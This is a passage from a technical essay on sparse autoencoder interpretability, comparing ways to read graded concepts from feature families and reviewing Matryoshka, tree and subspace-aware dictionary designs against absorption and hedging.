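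| Method | Tiles at 18° | Tiles at 72° | Anger level 1 | Anger level 5, with "furious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | 0.049 | 0.049 | 1 | 20 |
| Weighted mean of preferred values | 18° | 72° | 5 | 5 |
| Regression on the members | about 25° | about 65° | 1 | 5 |
| Projection onto decoder directions | 18° | 72° | 1 | 5 |

For tiles, the **sum of activations** shows that the concept is present but gives almost no information about its value. For absorption, adding the features is the right idea, but the plain sum counts all of the "furious" feature's activation, instead of only the part that points along the anger direction.

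An average over the group can still show where the group responds. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) plots the average activation of 14 SAE features, from a transformer trained on neural data, against the orientation and frequency of moving gratings. The group responds at only one of eight orientations. A group of 18 units, clustered the same way but without the SAE, responds more broadly. In effect, the 14 features together cover a single orientation, so reading the orientation of any given grating would require other groups.

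The **weighted mean** suits tiling, where the features' peaks are spread along the scale. It fails for a feature that rises along the whole scale, because its peak is at the end. The anger feature peaks at level 5, so the weighted mean is 5 even for a mildly annoyed complaint. A circular concept needs an average of directions instead of numbers, because if Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, the ordinary mean of the two is Thursday.

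A regression learns a weight for each member from labelled examples. It handles absorption well, and in this example it learns a weight of 1 for the anger feature and 0.25 for "furious" without using the decoder. It is less accurate on the tiles because their total activation is higher between two centres than at a centre, and fixed weights can't correct for that. The figures of 25 and 65 degrees assume values spread evenly over the scale. Dividing each activation by the total first removes most of the error and makes the reading independent of any change that scales all the activations equally.

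**Projection.** The fourth method takes the model's own activation vector and finds the closest point to it among all combinations of the members' decoder directions. The position of that point gives the value. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on weekdays and colours, and found that projection reproduced the shape of the original activations more faithfully than using the members' activations as coordinates or reconstructing from the members alone.

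Projection is also the most lenient method, because it doesn't use the encoder. The tiles at 0 and 18 degrees span the plane of the quarter circle, so projecting onto their directions gives the right answer at 72 degrees, where both features are inactive. Projection fills absorption gaps for the same reason. A good result shows that the members' directions contain the concept. To claim that the members' activations explain the behaviour, the researcher needs one of the first three methods.

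Engels and colleagues used a stricter method. They reconstructed activation vectors using only the features in the cluster, then looked at the principal components of the reconstructions. For weekdays and months, the first component mostly reflected strength, and the circle appeared in the second and third. They left out inputs on which none of these features was active. That is sensible when searching for shapes, but a test of coverage has to include those inputs because the family can't explain them.

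### A family that fits too well

A regression on a large enough feature family can fit almost any curve. At the centre of each tile on the quarter circle, only that tile is active, so the regression can match any six outputs at the six centres, including random ones. Testing on new sentences with the same six values would not reveal this, so the researcher also has to hold out some of the values.

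A regression with k irrelevant predictors and n observations has an expected R² of k/(n−1) on the data used to fit it, if the noise is normally distributed. With ten irrelevant features and 30 temperatures, the expected R² is therefore 0.34.

Choosing members by their correlation with the behaviour makes chance matches much more likely. Suppose a researcher measures a behaviour at 30 temperatures and searches 16,384 features whose activations are independent noise. The strongest correlation with the behaviour will typically be about 0.66, positive or negative. Real response curves are smoother than noise, which makes chance matches even more likely. If the researcher then reports that the chosen features predict the behaviour on the same data, the argument is circular, because the researcher chose them for that correlation.

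Choosing the family's members, fitting the reading and testing it should each use a different set of sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues followed this principle when comparing whole methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and reported its score on test data. They point out that picking the best of many SAEs by test score could create the illusion of an advantage. For graded behaviour, it's safer still to choose members by their response to the concept, without looking at the model's output.

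The test set should also contain a different kind of text from the one used to choose the family. One feature in the same study identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase. If a family is chosen from English sentences alone, every member could have the same gap.

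The researcher should compare the real family with **random families of equal size**, drawn from features that are active about as often on the same sentences and fitted by the same procedure. If the real family was chosen by a search, a random draw is too weak a comparison. In that case, the researcher should shuffle the concept's values among the sentences, repeat the entire search and see how well the best family does.

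Pictures of families also need a comparison, because they may be hand-picked. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) says that its main examples were cherry-picked after about an hour of filtering, but it also shows the first four units without selection. One of the four combines two separate concepts, with words such as "global" on one side and "believe" on the other. Engels and colleagues found their circles by looking through hundreds of clusters, though they also scored every GPT-2 cluster automatically. The weekday, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, so the circles stand out, but some clusters with no clear interpretation scored higher.

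**A penalty for each added member.** The Bayesian information criterion is a common choice. It selects the model with the lowest value of

n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where RSS is the sum of squared errors. With 100 observations, a new member must reduce the squared error by about 4.5 per cent to be worth adding. This takes no account of how many features the researcher searched. The extended version, which Bhalla and colleagues used when fitting their Ising model, adds a term that grows with the number of candidates. At their setting, a search through 16,384 features raises the required reduction to about 13 per cent.

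The penalty keeps an explanation short, but it may reduce its accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on more features did better on average, even on test data. They used 16 features when they wanted a classifier that people could interpret and 128 when they wanted performance.

**Other dictionary sizes.** The members of the family will change with the dictionary, so the researcher should repeat the selection in each one and compare the resulting values, not the feature names. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of features, dictionary size had little effect on average accuracy, while a higher L0 helped. A family that predicts the behaviour in one dictionary but fails in dictionaries of similar size is therefore suspect.

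### What a family adds to a linear probe

Even if a feature family passes all these controls, a linear probe might have done as well. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained classifiers on selected SAE features from Gemma-2-9B and compared them with five standard methods that used the model's activations directly.

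With plenty of balanced data, the SAE classifier had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. Adding it did not improve results on average when examples were few, one class was rare or some training labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the type of text changed, for example to a new language, the SAE classifier often did worse than logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe.

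They also found that a weak comparison can make an SAE classifier look better than it is. When the classifier could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, it beat probes restricted to the last token on 19.6 per cent of 60 tasks. That fell to 8.7 per cent when the probes could also use the whole text. A feature family and the probe it is compared with should therefore have access to the same tokens.

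None of these tasks has a graded answer, and a feature family might do better on tasks with one. But the main reason for the result also applies to graded tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. A family then leaves out most of that reconstruction.

Peng and colleagues nevertheless defend SAEs by distinguishing tasks that start from a known concept from tasks that search for unknown ones. To train a probe, a researcher must already have named the concept and labelled examples of it. An SAE produces a list of possible concepts without needing labelled examples, and the researcher can pick those that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. This is a good defence when the researcher doesn't yet know what drives a behaviour. A search of the dictionary might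 reveal that advice on clothing depends on rain as much as on temperature. The defence is weaker for a family chosen because its members respond to temperature, since the researcher has then named the concept and could have trained a probe.

The other reply is that a person can inspect the parts of a family. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that a classifier made of features can reveal several independent influences, while an ordinary probe gives only one combined direction. When the task was to tell human text from AI text, one effective feature was active mainly on punctuation, which led them to find that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. But they made the same discovery with logistic regression, by running it on other text and looking at where it responded most. The parts can also have misleading labels. One feature identified places in Italy almost perfectly, but its automatic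 description referred to names of researchers.

Engels and colleagues found a case where a family was more robust than a probe. They gave Mistral prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and changed the weekday by moving the activation to another point on the circle. They measured the effect by subtracting the model's score for the new answer from its score for the original one, so a negative difference means the edit worked. In layer 8, a probe fitted in the usual way gave −2.58, and one fitted within the plane of the weekday cluster gave −2.01. When they used the same two probes in layer 6, the ordinary one had almost no effect (0.03), but the one based on the cluster still gave −2.32.

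Clustering therefore seems to have found a plane that the model uses in more than one layer. Accuracy on a classification task wouldn't show this kind of advantage. But this result comes from a single concept with seven values, and the researchers used labels to place the days within the plane.

### The case for analysing one feature

A claim about one feature is simpler and easier to refute than a claim about a family, because a single gap in coverage shows that the feature can't be the whole explanation. With a family, the researcher can fill the gap by adding another feature, and may keep adding features until the family fits the data.

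Using fewer features can also make a result more reliable. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a standard set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, and found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Many of its apparent errors were ungrammatical sentences mislabelled as grammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the original label on 25 per cent.

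They then trained several classifiers on the original labels. Against the corrected labels, logistic regression, a classifier with 128 features and the single feature were about equally accurate overall. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature did best and logistic regression did considerably worse than the other two, probably because the larger classifiers had enough freedom to learn some of the labelling errors. The researchers chose this dataset after noticing the pattern, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often.

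In their tests on altered text, a classifier with one relevant feature did better than one with eight on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052 in AUC. They concluded that the third task, identifying politicians, needed all eight features.

Many useful claims don't require a family. For example, a researcher can directly test whether removing one feature makes a model less likely to recommend a coat at 5 degrees. If the claim covers the whole temperature scale, the researcher should still compare the family with the best single feature, among other alternatives. The researcher can fit both on the same sentences and compare their errors on the same held-out temperatures. Adding randomly chosen features to the single feature, until the set is as large as the family, shows how much of any improvement comes from size alone.

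## Dictionaries trained to keep a concept together

Splitting and absorption come from the training objective, so a different objective might produce the single unit that ordinary SAEs fail to provide. Some researchers have tried to protect broad features from narrower ones, while others have replaced the single decoder direction with a small group of directions. Several of these designs greatly reduce absorption, but nobody appears to have compared any of them with a behaviour curve. The evidence concerns how they represent concepts, mostly all-or-nothing ones.

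### Nested dictionaries

The best-tested design is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. In their main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 features form the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 form the next, and so on up to all 65,536. Each of the five dictionaries must reconstruct the activation vector without the features outside it. If x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from dictionary j, training minimises

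‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

plus a term that keeps features from dying.

The toy model of absorption helps to explain why this protects a broad feature. Put the parent's feature in an inner dictionary and the child's only in an outer one, and let δ again be the degree of absorption. On an input with both concepts, u + v, the outer dictionary still reconstructs perfectly. The inner one has only the parent's feature, with an activation of 1 − δ, so its error is

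‖u + v − (1 − δ)u‖² = 1 + δ²

In an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty, more absorption always lowers the loss, so the child's feature absorbs all of the parent's direction. In a two-level dictionary trained to keep the concept together, absorbing a fraction δ of that direction lowers the penalty by λδ at each level but adds δ² to the error. The loss is lowest at δ = λ, so with λ = 0.1 the child's feature absorbs a tenth of the parent's direction.

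Bussmann and colleagues saw the difference in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features kept the broad feature intact and also had separate features for both names.

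On Gemma-2-2B, they compared the design with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The cost is slightly worse reconstruction and about 50 per cent more training time.

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAEBench. With L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures. One of these measures checks whether zeroing a few features, usually 20, removes a bias from a classifier, such as one that uses gender to guess a person's profession. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on this test as the dictionary grew, while most other designs got worse. Another test changes features to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still naming French as its language. Unlike the first, this test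 measures the model's own output, but the answers are names, and the method selects a set of features to change rather than just one.

The advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and it did not appear on the bias test in Pythia-160M. The two papers are also only partly independent evidence, because they share two authors and use the same benchmark and the same layer of Gemma-2-2B.

### Nesting and continuous concepts

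A nested dictionary protects the features in its inner levels, but those features may not measure the value of a continuous concept. If an inner dictionary had only one feature for the quarter circle, it would be the one at 45 degrees, which can't distinguish 20 degrees from 70. Two features, at 0 and 90 degrees, could reconstruct the whole arc and leave no error for the outer levels to remove. This would keep the concept together, but as a pair of features. An inner dictionary with thousands of features could also tile a common concept by itself.

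*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found that, on average, five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, left continuous concepts spread over many features. Matryoshka SAEs may have done better than the other four, but the result gives no reason to think that nesting solves the problem.

Checking whether a response curve depends on dictionary size requires separately trained SAEs. Comparing the nested levels of a Matryoshka SAE would be misleading, because every feature in the smallest dictionary is also in all the larger ones by construction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* states that Matryoshka training (2025) does not guarantee the same useful features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

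### Mixed concepts in narrow dictionaries

The 1 in the inner dictionary's error of 1 + δ² arises because that dictionary has no feature for the child's direction v, not because of absorption. The parent's feature can reduce this error by tilting towards v. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes this as a general problem, in which a dictionary too narrow to give two correlated concepts separate features mixes them into one.

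The best tilt is easy to calculate for a single feature. Suppose that the encoder and decoder share a vector of length 1 at an angle φ from u, and that there is no L1 penalty or constant vector. The average error is lowest when

tan 2φ = 2P(both) / P(parent alone)

If both concepts occur on 5 per cent of inputs and the parent alone on 20 per cent, φ is about 13 degrees, and the feature contains 0.24 times as much of v as of u. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature SAE at these frequencies and found a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent the mixing, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the tilt doesn't make the feature active more often. If the concepts are correlated but each can occur alone, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If the concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature contains a negative amount of the missing concept.

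One experiment measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 features to a trained dictionary, continuing training, and comparing the old decoder directions with those in a copy given the same training without the additions. If an old feature had been carrying part of a missing concept, it should lose that part when the concept gets its own feature. In one case, the new feature was for style sheets in web pages, and the old feature that lost the largest component to it was for "rel", an attribute used in links to style sheets and other files.

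Hedging was much greater in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but some remained even with 65,536. Some of the decline may come from the method, because adding 64 features enlarges a dictionary of 128 features by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%.

For graded behaviour, hedging can make a mixture look like a measurement. Suppose a model has three all-or-nothing concepts, "warm" from 15 degrees, "hot" from 25 and "dangerous heat" from 35, with directions of length 1 at right angles. Four temperatures occur equally often, and the dictionary has one feature for all three concepts. The direction with the lowest reconstruction error gives these activations:

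| Temperature | "Warm" | "Hot" | "Dangerous heat" | Merged feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 30° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 40° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.66 |

The merged feature rises at every step, and its average curve would be smooth if the thresholds varied a little with the wording. It could predict a health warning that depends only on "dangerous heat", since a cut-off between 1.33 and 1.66 separates the cases. But ablating it at 40 degrees would remove only 54 per cent of the "dangerous heat" direction and 122 per cent of the "warm" direction. A larger ordinary dictionary might absorb the broader concepts and produce three features, each active at a single temperature. Neither the merged feature nor these three features would match the model's own concepts.

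This makes the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE less trustworthy than their absorption scores suggest, because they are narrow dictionaries. Hedging adds a positive amount of the child to the parent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative amount. Chanin and colleagues propose giving the inner levels less weight so that these amounts cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave a nearly perfect result. On Gemma-2-2B, they gave each of five levels 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved the scores for splitting, for classification with few features and for isolating concepts, compared with both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. The bias-removal score was better with higher weights, for reasons they could not explain. They show that a single weight can't always balance hedging and absorption for every feature,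 and their tests did not include a graded concept.

### Trees of features

A Matryoshka SAE encourages broad features but doesn't record which narrower features belong to them. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds this relation into the dictionary by assigning each child feature a parent and setting the child to zero whenever the parent is inactive. This rule may be necessary because, as Dorrell showed, an optimal ordinary dictionary never contains a parent and child related in this way. The training loss also requires the features from the top of the tree down to each level to reconstruct the input together, and the SAE periodically moves dead child features to parents that need more children.

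Cao and colleagues show that joint activity alone is poor evidence that two features belong together. In one example, a parent feature was active mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and three child features were active only when it was. Two of the children covered special cases of time, but the third responded to political words such as "Republican", on which the parent was only weakly active. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's decoder direction to align with a probe for the child's concept. The example also shows that a weak activation in a response curve may reflect either a small amount of the concept or something unrelated.

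In the paper's tests, Tree SAEs produced substantially more valid parent-child pairs than earlier designs and performed about as well as the best of them on absorption and splitting. The count of valid pairs somewhat favours Tree SAEs because it uses the same two conditions that their training enforces. The tree constrains whether the parent is active, but not how strongly. An anger feature with an activation of 0.1 on a "furious" complaint would satisfy the rule, although the multi-level loss should discourage such a low value. The experiments don't include a comparison with graded output, which would show whether it does.

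*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) proposes a related design in which each broad feature has its own small SAE, used only when the broad feature is active. For example, a broad feature indicates that the text is about a dog, and a low-dimensional space contains the breeds. For temperature, this design would separate the presence of a temperature from its value, but representing the value would still take several numbers.

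### Subspaces instead of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the space itself the unit of the dictionary. They argue that single directions are badly suited to concepts with several dimensions. Let d be the number of dimensions, t the length of the concept's vectors, ε the largest error allowed, and k the number of features that can be active on the concept at once. If k is less than d, the number of features needed is at least

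C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. With one active feature, the exponent is d − 1, so the number grows exponentially with the dimension. For a full circle and an error of 10 per cent, each direction covers 5.7 degrees on either side, and the concept needs 32 features if activations can't be negative. Once k reaches d, the bound no longer applies, and d directions are enough if their activations can be negative.

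The exponential growth mostly doesn't apply to graded concepts. The proof assumes that the concept fills a patch of the sphere in its d dimensions, but a temperature or character count traces a curve. The number of features needed to cover a curve grows only in proportion to its length divided by the error, however many dimensions it bends through. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku lies mostly in six dimensions, and ten features reconstruct it closely.

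Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that training drives an SAE towards one active feature per concept, because this lowers the L1 penalty, as in Dorrell's argument about rays. They prove that a compact set of d features at right angles is not the best solution, because rotating a spare feature to lie between them eventually lowers the loss. But the loss stays flat until the rotation passes a certain angle, so the proof doesn't show that training, which follows the slope of the loss, would find this path. The proof also assumes vectors of equal length and an ideal encoder. When Michaud and colleagues varied the vectors' length in their ring experiments, trained SAEs settled on a compact set.

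A Subspace-Aware SAE (SASA) replaces each feature with a group of r decoder directions. The encoder computes a vector of r numbers, which can be negative, for each group and keeps the groups with the longest vectors. A kept group can use all its directions, and it counts as one selection however many it uses. A penalty also discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, under conditions that include r being at least d, the best solution puts the whole concept in one group.

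They trained SASA and five ordinary designs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same data:

| Design | Absorption | Interpretability score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | 0.046 | 0.833 | 98.9% |
| TopK | 0.114 | 0.831 | 99.3% |
| BatchTopK | 0.192 | 0.840 | 99.3% |
| Gated | 0.240 | 0.669 | 100% |
| ReLU | 0.267 | 0.710 | 100% |
| JumpReLU | 0.553 | 0.698 | 100% |

SASA had much less absorption with only slightly worse reconstruction. The improvement was smaller in a separate comparison on Mistral-7B, where absorption was 24.0 per cent for the ordinary SAE and 18.3 per cent for SASA, although SASA was trained on half as much data. The comparisons don't include a Matryoshka SAE, which would be the most relevant baseline for absorption.

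In GPT-2, one group of six directions responded to weekdays, months, years and seasons, and arranged the seasons in a cycle. Engels and colleagues had found clusters totalling 35 features for these concepts. But the group is very broad, and its strength alone isn't enough to tell whether the text mentions a Tuesday or a year. It takes 14 dimensions to account for 90 per cent of the variance in the activations for these words, so six directions can't capture all of it.

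### From which feature to which coordinate

Even if a group contains exactly one concept, its strength need not follow the concept's value. On the quarter circle, a group with two directions would have a strength of 1 at every point. The value is in the two coordinates, and training doesn't determine which coordinates those are. Rotating them, with a matching rotation of the decoder directions, leaves the reconstruction, the choice of groups and the penalty unchanged. The theorem itself states that the best solution is unique only up to such a rotation. Two equally good training runs could therefore give these results:

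| Value | Group strength | First run: coordinates | Second run: coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1.00, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| 45° | 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.00, 0 |
| 90° | 1 | 0, 1.00 | 0.71, 0.71 |

In the second run, the second coordinate rises almost linearly along the scale, while the first doesn't separate 0 from 90. A researcher with only that run might conclude that the model has a single graded feature for the concept, although the other run contains the same information in a different form.

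The researcher can rotate the coordinates until one of them tracks the concept or predicts the behaviour, but this amounts to fitting a small linear probe. A probe restricted to two or six dimensions is far less likely to fit by chance than one with access to all 768 in GPT-2. It still needs labelled values, and a test on values not used to choose the rotation.

Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide interpretable coordinates within it, and leave steering to future work. A causal test on the quarter circle would change the coordinates from those for 20 degrees to those for 60 while keeping the group's strength at 1. It would then check whether the model's answer changes to the one it normally gives at 60. Scaling the whole group would not test this, because it changes the strength but not the value.
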